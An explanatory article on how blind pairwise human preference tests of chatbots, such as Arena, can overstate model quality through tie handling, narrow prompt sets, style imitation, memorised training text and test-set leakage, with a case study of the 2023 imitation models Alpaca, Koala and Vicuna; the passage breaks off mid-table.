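# Why blind human preference tests of chatbots can overstate model quality: memorised training text, narrow prompts and evaluator design

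## How a blind preference test of chatbots works

A chatbot is a program, built on a large language model, that answers written requests. Many requests, such as those for a cover letter or travel advice, have no answer key, so developers and researchers often ask people to judge the answers. They usually use a blind pairwise comparison, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt, without knowing which model wrote which, and says which is better. After enough of these comparisons, the organiser can rank the models.

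The best-known test of this kind is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Research groups also run smaller tests with a fixed list of prompts and paid judges. In both kinds, a weak model has sometimes scored close to a strong one even though other measurements showed a large gap between them. Apparent parity is a preference result that puts two models close together, whatever the real gap in ability.

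### From prompt to vote

The organiser first needs prompts. Their mix of topics, difficulty, length and language is called the prompt distribution, and changing it can change which model wins. Each model then answers each prompt, usually only once, although a second answer would generally be different because chatbots choose their words partly at random.

Next the organiser removes the model names and places the two answers side by side in random order. A rater, who may be paid or a volunteer, reads both and picks one, or declares a tie if the test allows it. The organiser then adds up the votes.

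Some raters favour the answer on one side of the screen, so a model that always appeared on that side would have an unfair advantage. Placing the answers at random splits these raters' votes evenly between the models, but the votes still carry no information about quality. Suppose one vote in five goes to the left-hand answer whatever it contains, and the other four favour the stronger model 70% of the time. The stronger model then wins 66% of the votes instead of 70%. Careless voting of any kind also pulls the result towards 50%, which makes the weaker model look closer to the stronger one than it is.

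Voters in Arena's ordinary comparisons seem to favour the answer on one side only slightly. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 English-language votes from 2024 and 2025. The left-hand answer won 34% of them and the right-hand answer 35%.

### Fixed prompt sets and open sites

In one main form of the test, researchers fix a list of prompts in advance and hire crowdworkers, who are paid per task through an online labour platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, to judge the answers. The developers of Koala, a 2023 chatbot, compared it with a similar model named Alpaca this way. With a fixed list, every model answers the same questions, and all raters can use the same written criteria. Several people can also judge the same pair of answers, so researchers can measure how much they agree. But the raters judge answers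 to questions they never asked, and may not know or care what a good answer would be. A published list can also end up in the training data of later models.

That last risk was one reason for building an open site. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a page with no preset prompts, where visitors type whatever they like and receive answers from two anonymous models. Visitors who cannot choose after the first replies can keep chatting until they prefer one model, or press "tie" or "both are bad". The designers asked visitors to choose between two answers rather than grade each one because they saw no practical way to get so many people to use the same grading scale.

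The visitor therefore knows what the question was for, which a crowdworker often does not. But Fradkin and colleagues point out that voting is voluntary and that each prompt receives one vote, so nobody can check on the site itself whether a second person would have judged the same two answers the same way.

The procedure today is close to the original. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the site reveals both models' names after the vote and draws a new pair for the next prompt. The user can continue the same conversation with the new pair. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, an analysis of votes from April to July 2025, explains that both new models receive the winning answer as context. About 70% of the votes in that period were the first in their session.

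Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models in January 2024. Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 votes and 427 models in its text leaderboard of 22 November 2026. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it can appear on the leaderboard. The site usually gives each public model an equal chance of selection, and companies may also test unreleased variants under code names.

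Not every vote survives to the final count. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) gives the main filters:

- Since July 2025 the site has kept only a limited number of votes on any heavily repeated prompt, a rule that discards around 10% of all votes.
- Another filter drops conversations in which a visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4%.
- Since September 2025 the site has also removed votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

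In May 2026, Arena started counting votes from direct chats, where a visitor talks to one model of their choice. It had already begun turning 10% of these chats into blind comparisons. Their prompts are longer and harder than those in Arena's other comparisons, and more of them concern code. Voters in these chats also favoured the left-hand answer, so Arena now estimates this bias and corrects for it when it computes its scores.

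### Win rates and the arithmetic of ties

The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, but ties make it ambiguous. A model that records 25 wins, 35 ties and 40 losses in 100 comparisons with a rival has a win rate of 25% if ties are counted in the total and about 38% if they are excluded.

| Way of counting | The model | Its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Outright wins only | 25% | 40% |
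| Each tie as half a win | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| Ties left out | 38.5% | 61.5% |
| "Equal or better" | 60% | 75% |

All four rows describe the same votes. The model was equal to or better than its rival in 60% of cases, and the rival was equal to or better than the model in 75%. These figures add up to 135% because both include the ties, and readers need both to tell which model did better. A developer could truthfully announce only the 60%, and many readers would take its model for the stronger of the two.

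Of the votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed, 17% were ties and 15% were "both are bad", so nearly a third had no winner. Researchers score these votes differently. Fradkin and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each answer and treat "both are bad" as a separate outcome. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a reissue of Arena votes for research, also gives half a point for a tie but scores "both are bad" as zero, the same as a loss. With the vote shares above, an average model would score about 43% under the Stanford coding, not the 50% a reader might expect.

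In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the usual assumption that a tie means two models are equally good. They replayed three sets of Arena votes in time order, predicting each result from the scores so far and then updating the scores. When they stopped updating the scores after ties, their predictions became 0.5% to 3% more accurate in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though ties were still among the results to predict.

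They then had the language model GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 of the prompts for difficulty. Draws were 37% more likely on the prompts graded easiest. The gap between two models' ratings made almost no difference, and even in the tenth of pairings with the largest gaps, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely. The gain in prediction is small, and the difficulty grades come from a language model. Still, the pattern suggests that many ties have more to do with the prompt than with the models. A method that treats every tie as evidence that two models are equal will push scores together when the prompts are easy.

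### From votes to scores

With 427 models, a table of win rates for every pair would be unreadable, and many pairs would have few votes or none. Arena therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each chatbot a single score R and predicts win rates from differences in score:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. It uses all the votes together, so it can compare two models that were never matched directly through the opponents they share. The site began with Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' scores after each game. It switched to this fitting procedure in December 2023 because it gave "significantly more stable ratings", according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that then ran the site.

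Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every score would not change them. Arena sets the overall level by holding one old chatbot at a fixed score. The 400 is a convention from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Chiang and colleagues write the same statistical model with natural logarithms, and one unit on their scale equals about 174 points on the public one.

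On the November 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520. By the formula, a 7-point gap means the leader should win 51% of comparisons between the two. It should win 55% against the model in fifteenth place, which had 1,493 points. Against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model 222 points behind on 1,305, it should win 78%, which still leaves the small model winning more than one comparison in five.

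A predicted 78% does not mean 78% outright wins if the fit counted each tie as half a win for each side. Tang and colleagues report that Arena's 2023 method counted a tie as both a win and a loss. Arena can also add terms to the fit for length and formatting, an adjustment known as style control. The score then compares answers of similar style, which is not quite the comparison that raters made.

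Chance also affects the scores. When two models are evenly matched, 1,000 votes without ties leave a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, or about 22 points of score. Establishing a 7-point lead in score by direct comparison would take roughly 9,500 votes between the two models. Arena therefore publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's position and treats two models as tied when their ranges overlap. These ranges account for chance in which votes came in, but not for a fault that all the votes share. More votes of the same kind would narrow the ranges without correcting that fault.

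### What the result estimates

A win rate, or a score used in its place, estimates an average preference over a particular set of prompts, answers and raters. Changing any of these can change the number even if the models stay the same.

LMArena's 2025 analysis shows how the choice of prompts can affect rankings. When the analysts added later votes in a session to the first ones, every Gemini model lost points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained. Part of the reason seems to be which model wrote the preceding answer, since the Gemini models did better when it came from another Gemini model. Both sets of votes give legitimate rankings, but for different situations.

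Fradkin and colleagues had a language model score every answer in their sample for factual accuracy, from 0 to 10. Differences between the models' average scores accounted for only 9% of the variation, and the rest was among answers from the same model. Some of that remaining variation must come from differences in how difficult the prompts were. But it helps explain why win rates are so close to 50%, since the weaker model may give the better answer in any single comparison.

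An average win rate can hide differences between raters. A model can win 60% of comparisons because every rater leans slightly towards it, or because six raters in ten always prefer it and the other four never do. Fradkin and colleagues found that Arena's voters differ widely in their preferences for features such as tables and answer length.

A vote doesn't usually record how much better the winning answer was. An answer gets one win whether it is slightly better worded or avoids a dangerous mistake. Some tests record more detail, such as an NVIDIA comparison tool with five grades, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. A scale like this preserves some of the information that a single vote loses.

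### What blinding controls

Hiding the models' names prevents reputation from directly affecting the vote. A rater who knows that an answer comes from a famous laboratory may read it more generously. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while both models are anonymous count towards the rankings. The *FAQ* gives fairness as the reason but does not estimate how large the bias would otherwise be.

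Blinding is imperfect because a regular user might recognise a model from its usual layout or phrasing. Arena's filter detects when visitors ask a model for its name, but it can't detect this kind of recognition. In comparisons that began as direct chats, Arena also found that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model the visitor had been talking to. This may be because visitors recognised the models, or because a model does better when it continues text from its own family, as the Gemini results suggest. Arena corrects for the advantage but has not determined its cause.

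Hiding the model's name still leaves the rater open to influence from everything in the answer itself. A long, confident and neatly formatted answer looks just as good without the name. So does a memorised passage, which reproduces text from the model's training data word for word or nearly so. A rater who sees a good paragraph cannot tell whether the model could write another like it on a less familiar subject.

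Voters in a blind test may miss factual errors because nothing requires them to check for them. Fradkin and colleagues estimated that Arena voters valued accuracy more than any other attribute, including features of style, although its weight varied a good deal with the prompt and the person. However, they measured accuracy with a language model that read the same answers. If an error was plausible enough to fool both the voter and the model, they would have scored the answer as accurate and the vote as well informed.

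## The 2023 imitation models that seemed to match ChatGPT

The best-documented case of chatbots appearing to match a stronger model dates from the spring of 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months earlier, and Meta had just given researchers access to LLaMA, a family of language models small enough for a university group to adapt. LLaMA was a base model, trained only to continue text, and it often failed to do what a user asked. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, a short second round of training on examples of good answers. Writing thousands of answers by hand is slow, so several groups collected them from OpenAI's models instead. A model fine-tuned on a stronger model's outputs is called an imitation model. Three of them, Alpaca, Koala and Vicuna, soon seemed to come close to the systems they copied.

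### Three claims of near parity

*Alpaca*, by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, described the first of these models, which cost less than $600 to make. The team started with 175 hand-written examples and used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the same period as ChatGPT, to generate 52,000 instructions with answers. They then spent three hours fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on this data. That model has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

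The five student authors compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 themselves, in a blind pairwise test on everyday requests such as emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89, and the report does not mention ties. Taori and colleagues were surprised by the result and warned that the test was limited in scale and diversity. They also noticed that Alpaca seemed to invent facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which has not been true since 1974.

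Allowing for chance in a sample of 179 votes, the true win rate could have been anywhere from 43% to 58%. The same Stanford group ran a larger retest for *AlpacaFarm* (2023), using 805 prompts and 16 crowdworkers chosen from 34 candidates for agreeing with the researchers on a trial set. The crowdworkers could not declare a tie. Alpaca won 40.7% of the comparisons with text-davinci-003, slightly below the earlier range, while the base LLaMA won 6.5%.

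The retest also made another 7-billion-parameter model, which the group had trained further on human preferences, appear to match ChatGPT. It won 55.1% of comparisons against text-davinci-003, while ChatGPT won 52.9%. This was probably because the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and their raters preferred longer ones. Without the limit, and with a language model as the judge, ChatGPT won 89% and the small model 44%.

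To build Koala, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on public data, including ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and Alpaca's 52,000 examples. About 100 crowdworkers then compared Koala's answers with those of other models on two sets of 180 prompts each. One was Alpaca's test set. The other contained real user queries from the web, excluding any that closely resembled the training data. The researchers also removed coding prompts and non-English prompts, because they did not think crowdworkers could judge those answers reliably.

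Koala at least tied with ChatGPT in over half the cases, though ChatGPT may still have won more often.

Koala's result against Alpaca depended on the prompt list. On Alpaca's prompts, the two models did about equally well. On the web queries, raters preferred Koala in nearly half the cases and rated it at least equal in 70%. Counting each tie as half a win, changing only the prompts raised Koala's win rate from about 50% to just under 60%. Geng and colleagues pointed out that the web queries resembled Koala's training data, just as Alpaca's prompts resembled Alpaca's. They argued that the web queries were also closer to what people ask chatbots in practice. That may well be true, but readers who saw only one of the two results would have judged Koala differently depending on which one they saw.

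Vicuna's headline figure, 90% of ChatGPT's quality, came from scores given by OpenAI's GPT-4, not by human raters. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the developers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people post their exchanges with ChatGPT. They then had GPT-4 write 80 questions and mark the answers out of 10. Vicuna scored 638 points in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

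GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal or better on 45% of the questions and preferred ChatGPT's on the other 55%, a result that is easy to miss if the ratio of their marks is mistaken for a win rate. The marks were also generous, since even the base LLaMA received 513 out of 800. They also depended on which model Vicuna was compared with. Its answers earned 704 points when GPT-4 read them beside Alpaca's, but 638 beside ChatGPT's. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote to the claim.

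The first Arena votes showed a clearer gap. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) covers about 13,000 votes on 13 models from late April and early May. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, had an Elo rating of 1,155, Vicuna 1,083, Koala 1,022 and a 13-billion-parameter Alpaca 904. At those ratings, GPT-3.5-turbo should have won 60% of its comparisons with Vicuna, 68% with Koala and 81% with Alpaca. These early ratings are based on few votes, but they suggest that blind voters could tell the models apart when they asked whatever they liked, including the questions about code that Koala's developers had left out.

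### Raters and benchmarks on the same models

Koala's developers soon began to doubt results like their own. With one more colleague, they trained a new series of imitation models and tested them with crowdworkers and on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. They reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) that the two kinds of test gave sharply different results.

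Their main training set combined three sources:

- about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, after they had removed duplicates and conversations in other languages
- about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection that pairs them with human answers to the same questions
- 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on two public Discord servers

The prompts were varied, and a typical query shared little wording with even the most similar other query in the set. The researchers fine-tuned three base models, which were GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and two LLaMA models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They also varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

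For the human test, 71 crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. As with Koala, the researchers had removed prompts that were too similar to the training data, about code or not in English. The workers all lived in English-speaking countries and had an approval rating of at least 95% on earlier tasks. They saw the two answers in random order and chose the better one or called them equal. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

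The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in the other 30% of comparisons, so if more than 40% were ties, ChatGPT won more often than the model did. The result is still remarkable for a model of that size.

Crowdworkers' ratings hardly changed with more imitation data but rose with a larger base model. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings showed the same two trends, although they favoured ChatGPT somewhat more than the crowdworkers' ratings did.

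Gudibande and colleagues tested the models on three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks; and Natural Questions, which tests facts of the kind found in Wikipedia. The imitation models trained on the broad set showed little or no gain over the base models, and sometimes did worse, however much ChatGPT text they were trained on. Using a larger base model did raise the scores.

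The researchers then tried a narrower kind of imitation. They fine-tuned the LLaMA models only on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions. The conference version of the paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), added a similar experiment on summarising news articles. For this, they trained the models on ChatGPT's summaries of passages from a different summarisation dataset.

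| Model | Fine-tuning data | Natural Questions (% correct) | News summaries (word overlap with a reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | Broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | Targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | Broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | Targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

On Natural Questions, the larger LLaMA began 11 points behind ChatGPT. Broad imitation widened the gap to 16 points, and targeted imitation narrowed it to 4. On summaries, both kinds of imitation helped, and for the smaller LLaMA broad imitation helped almost as much as targeted imitation. Gudibande and colleagues call this a slight improvement, but the rise from 22.1 to 28.7 closes more than a third of the gap with ChatGPT. It also seems to conflict with their statement that broad imitation brought no gain on any benchmark they measured.

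"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" attributes the models' failure on other tasks to the small amount of imitation data. A model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, the long first stage in which it is trained on a large part of the web, and the imitation data was roughly a thousandth the size of the pre-training text.

### What the models had copied

The imitation models had gained little knowledge, so Gudibande and colleagues examined whether the style of their answers could explain the good ratings. They compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also compared a second set of ChatGPT answers with the first, to see how closely ChatGPT matches itself.

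| Feature of the answers | Base LLaMA | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Words shared with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

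The imitation model's tone reached ChatGPT's level after fine-tuning on 20 million tokens. After 150 million, the model used lists almost exactly when ChatGPT did, and its answers were nearly as close in length to ChatGPT's as a second ChatGPT answer would be. Fine-tuning had therefore made its answers resemble ChatGPT's in the very features that raters notice first.

One pair of answers, for example, explains how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both methods train a program by reward. REINFORCE adjusts the program's choices directly from the rewards that follow, while actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how good a situation is and so makes learning steadier. ChatGPT's answer opens with an overview, lists three changes, including the critic and its steadying effect, and ends with a short summary.

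The imitation model's answer has the same layout, with four numbered differences in the middle. The first is that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but standard REINFORCE has no critic. The third is that actor-critic methods learn "the policy and actor simultaneously", which is meaningless because the actor is the policy. Gudibande and colleagues judged the answer completely inaccurate. A rater who had never studied reinforcement learning would have had little reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer, and might have preferred the imitation model's because it listed four differences.

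### Whether the raters were wrong

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers who lack expertise or time may miss factual errors in a confident, well-organised answer. The actor-critic example shows that such errors occurred, but the researchers chose it as an illustration. They did not report a fact-check of the answers to all 255 prompts, so their results don't show how many favourable ratings went to answers with serious mistakes.

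Some of those ratings may have been correct, because the benchmarks measured abilities that most of the crowdworkers' prompts did not require. HumanEval is the clearest example, since it tests programming and the researchers had removed every prompt about code from the human test. A model can be bad at programming and at recalling dates and still suggest a decent name for a bakery. If most of the 255 prompts were requests of that kind, the raters judged the models fairly, but on a narrower range of tasks than readers assumed.

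Results by category suggest this accounts for part of the gap. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives win rates on 80 two-part questions, averaged over each model's opponents, with ties apparently not counted as wins. On humanities questions, Vicuna-13B's win rate was 47.5% and GPT-3.5's was 53.8%. On mathematics questions, the rates were 18.0% and 63.8%. A test made up mostly of questions like the humanities ones would have shown the two models close together, even with careful raters.

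The Natural Questions scores may understate what the models know, because the benchmark counts an answer only if it matches the expected text exactly. A model that has learned to reply in full paragraphs can lose points for facts it gets right, even when the prompt asks for one or two words. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the falls to a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The 6,000 generated questions used for targeted training can't have contained the answers to most of the test, so much of the gain probably came from teaching LLaMA to give short answers that it could already have produced. The fall from 20 to 15 is therefore weak evidence that the model lost knowledge, but better evidence that training on 50,000 varied conversations and some 37,000 other exchanges did not supply what ChatGPT had and LLaMA lacked.

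OpenAI has not disclosed ChatGPT's training data. Gudibande and colleagues note that the data may have included benchmark questions, which would have inflated ChatGPT's scores and the measured gap between it and the imitation models.

The improvement that raters saw was more than cosmetic. A base model often drifts off topic instead of answering, and fine-tuning fixes much of that. In the *AlpacaFarm* test, it raised LLaMA's win rate against the same opponent from 6.5% to 40.7%. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models also wrote less toxic text than the base models, having picked up some of ChatGPT's caution. Users have good reason to value both changes, but it was a mistake to infer from them that the models had caught up with ChatGPT in general.

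### Preference and ability can move separately

Two other groups soon found that imitation could raise benchmark scores. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuned LLaMA models on 12 public datasets, some written by people and some by OpenAI's models. Training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on ShareGPT conversations raised its MMLU score from 42.3 to 49.3, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.5 to 27.0. ChatGPT scored 67.9 and 76.0. The same training lowered the model's score on a test in 11 languages from 43.2 to 30.5. The MMLU gain was also smaller, at 2.6 points, for the largest and strongest LLaMA, which has 65 billion parameters.

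*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a similar gain for Vicuna. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 35.2 on MMLU before fine-tuning and 47.1 after training on the full set of conversations. This contradicts the finding that more ShareGPT data doesn't improve MMLU scores. Differences in exam format can't fully explain the contradiction. Wang and colleagues gave their models no worked examples before each question, which would favour a model trained to follow instructions, but Gudibande and colleagues used five, and so did the Vicuna tests. Differences in training may be responsible, but no experiment has isolated the cause.

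The Vicuna results also contain some of the clearest evidence that preference scores and knowledge can improve separately. The developers trained one version on only 3,000 selected conversations. GPT-4 gave it an average mark of 5.95 out of 10, compared with 2.74 for the base model, but its MMLU score was just 2 points higher. Training on the full set added almost 10 more points on MMLU but raised the GPT-4 mark only to 6.00, so the preference score alone would have shown almost no benefit from the extra data. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, a few thousand good conversations were enough to teach the model a style preferred by GPT-4 and, approximately, by people.

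Wang and colleagues found an even wider split between two versions of the same 13-billion-parameter model. The version trained on worked solutions written by people scored 40.0 on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, and the version trained on ShareGPT scored 27.0. GPT-4, rather than a human judge, then compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003 on general requests that involved little mathematics. The model trained on worked solutions won 6.0% of its comparisons, and the ShareGPT model won 70.5%. The result shows that a preference test can rank two models badly for a reader who cares about an ability the prompts don't test.

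Human raters could see a gap in the right conditions. Wang and colleagues had answers to 332 prompts compared by 18 researchers and students, who found a clear difference between ChatGPT and the group's best model, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model named Tülu. The raters also judged whether each answer was acceptable on its own, meaning it had no significant errors. GPT-4 had rated a 7-billion-parameter Tülu, trained partly on outputs from OpenAI's models, above a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data, but the human raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

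### The verdict on imitation since then

The 2023 preprint called imitation "a false promise" and argued that, with the methods of the time, only an unwieldy amount of imitation data or a better base model could close the gap. The conference version kept the title but softened the conclusion. It said that imitation helps a model follow instructions and avoid toxic output, but falls short of its full promise. Both versions advised developers to work on better base models.

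The open models that came closest to GPT-3.5 later that year had larger base models. In its December 2023 leaderboard, LMSYS listed Tulu-2-DPO-70B, a 70-billion-parameter successor to Tülu, with 1,105 points, just behind the June version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with 1,112. This fits the advice about base models, but the scores also come from human preferences, which had overstated the quality of the smaller models, so they are worth checking against other measurements.

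Since then, the strongest case for imitation has come from reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. Developers now often train a smaller student model on a larger teacher's steps, which is called distillation. This resembles what the Alpaca and Koala groups did, except that the training text includes the steps as well as the finished answer. According to *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026), this can transfer much of a teacher's reasoning ability and works substantially better than training on final answers alone. Some companies hide their models' steps to prevent such copying. For the paper, researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct plausible steps from the answers and brief summaries that remain visible, and students trained on these reconstructions also improved substantially.

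Style and ability are harder to separate in this setting. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares a distilled model with one that had learned by trial and error alone, on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The distilled model often went back over earlier steps, tried other approaches and used words such as "wait" and "maybe", which the other model almost never used. The researchers suggest that the distilled model explores alternatives more actively, and they attribute its better performance to this flexibility. Copying a teacher model's habit of checking its work may therefore help a student model get the right answer, whereas copying ChatGPT's lists and confident tone did not improve LLaMA's knowledge of actor-critic methods.

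It could also be a new kind of surface imitation, in which the student repeats the phrases of careful thought without gaining its benefits. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) separately measures whether students of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, get the answer right and whether they write more steps on the problems that take people longer. The distilled students' accuracy at the first attempt averaged 90% across six sets of problems, from 98% on the easiest set to 67% on the hardest. A fluent solution with a wrong answer earned nothing.

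The 2023 conclusion about imitation was therefore too broad. Imitation can pass on real ability when the training text demonstrates the skill and the base model is strong enough to learn it, as the targeted experiments of Gudibande and colleagues already suggested. Their warning about evaluation has held up better than their pessimism about imitation, because a rater who does not check the answer may see little difference between a model that has learned to reason and one that has learned only to sound careful.

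## How memorised text can make an answer look better than the model

A memorised passage can win votes in a blind test without showing how well the model would write on a less familiar subject. Such text gets into an answer mainly because the model stored a passage during pre-training, was fine-tuned on the test prompt or a close variant, or learned a stock answer to a popular request.

### Passages stored from pre-training

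In pre-training, a model learns to predict each token of a huge body of text from the tokens before it. Famous speeches, software licences and encyclopedia entries appear in this text many times. Each repetition raises the probability the model assigns to the exact wording, until the model can write out the whole passage.

A model is most likely to reproduce a memorised passage when it is given the opening words. As Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), the standard test for memorisation takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. They also gave commercial models from 2025 the opening of the first Harry Potter novel and asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the book almost word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. But most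 of their attempts on 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

An ordinary question can also prompt a model to reproduce memorised text. A request to explain a well-known subject tends to draw the model towards wording that appeared many times in its training text, and the answer may join several memorised fragments. A rater would have to search for a source to tell such an answer from newly composed text, and the task doesn't include that search.

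Even experts can miss borrowed material when nobody has told them to look for it. In an earlier experiment, specialists reading a shuffled set of research proposals rated the AI-written ones as more novel than the human ones. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume plagiarism and look for it in 50 AI-written research documents. The experts found that 24% of the documents copied or borrowed heavily from existing papers, whose authors agreed. These documents included two of the four proposals that the earlier team had published as examples. The system that wrote most of the proposals could also search the literature, so the 24% does not measure memorisation.

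### Test prompts seen in fine-tuning

Test-set leakage occurs when a model's training data contains test prompts or close variants of them. It matters most in fine-tuning, where the training set is small and each prompt comes with a good answer to copy. Training may also repeat each example, as Koala's did.

Leakage is often accidental. Developers may collect conversations from users who tried a published test prompt, generate new training questions from old test questions, or download a public dataset without noticing that it includes the test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined data for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish all its training data. They found that one fine-tuning dataset contained at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers had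 reported Olmo 3's score. The developers have since corrected the error.

A model that has trained on a leaked test prompt gives the answer it practised, and it may also do better on similar prompts. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the half the model had not seen. Training on texts that only resembled MuSR items hardly changed the scores. The gain did not carry over to a related set of detective puzzles, although Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on those in any case.

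*Hubble* (2025) reports less spillover. It deliberately placed test items in the training data, then tested the models on paired versions in which a small change of wording reverses the correct answer. Training on one version did not help the models with the other. The results may differ because Spiesberger and colleagues included step-by-step solutions in the training, which teach a method as well as an answer.

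A rater in a preference test could recognise a memorised answer only by also seeing the model attempt a new problem of equal difficulty, and raters rarely see both.

### Stock answers to popular requests

A model can also learn to favour one response to a common request without copying any single source. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a chatbot that received the same request for a coffee joke five times. Each time, it replied that the coffee had filed a police report because it "got mugged".

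Part of the cause is that most chatbots are trained on human preferences. Suppose several jokes are equally good, but raters slightly prefer text that was already likely under the base model, and this preference has weight α. Developers usually apply a penalty of strength β to keep the trained model close to the base model. Zhang and colleagues show that, in the ideal solution, each joke's new probability is proportional to its old one raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, a joke that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. A mild preference among raters can therefore make a model that used to produce many jokes repeat the same one.

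Models are most likely to give memorised answers to short, popular requests. If a test collects only one answer per prompt, a rater who sees a joke about coffee can't tell that the model would give the same joke again tomorrow. The rater may reasonably vote for the joke, but a user who wants ten different jokes learns little from that vote.

### How much current models recall

The measured amount of memorised text in ordinary answers depends heavily on the minimum length of a match. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave 3,696 everyday writing prompts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. They then searched 10 terabytes of web text for strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared in the answers. Such strings made up about 7% to 15% of the answers' text, depending on the model, and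 more than 27% when the prompt asked for an encyclopedia entry. The typical human text written for comparable tasks contained none.

Fifty characters is about eight or nine words, so some matches are ordinary phrases. To separate these from memorised text, Aerni and colleagues asked each model to write news articles about events from before and after its training data ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that about half of that overlap was memorised and the rest was phrases common in news reports. Longer matches were much rarer, with about 2.5% of answers containing a matching string of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000.

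In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech chose three models whose developers had published the training text, so they could search it. The largest was the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. The researchers counted outputs that shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with a training document.

| What the model received | Outputs with a long match |
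|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence similar to the training text | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |
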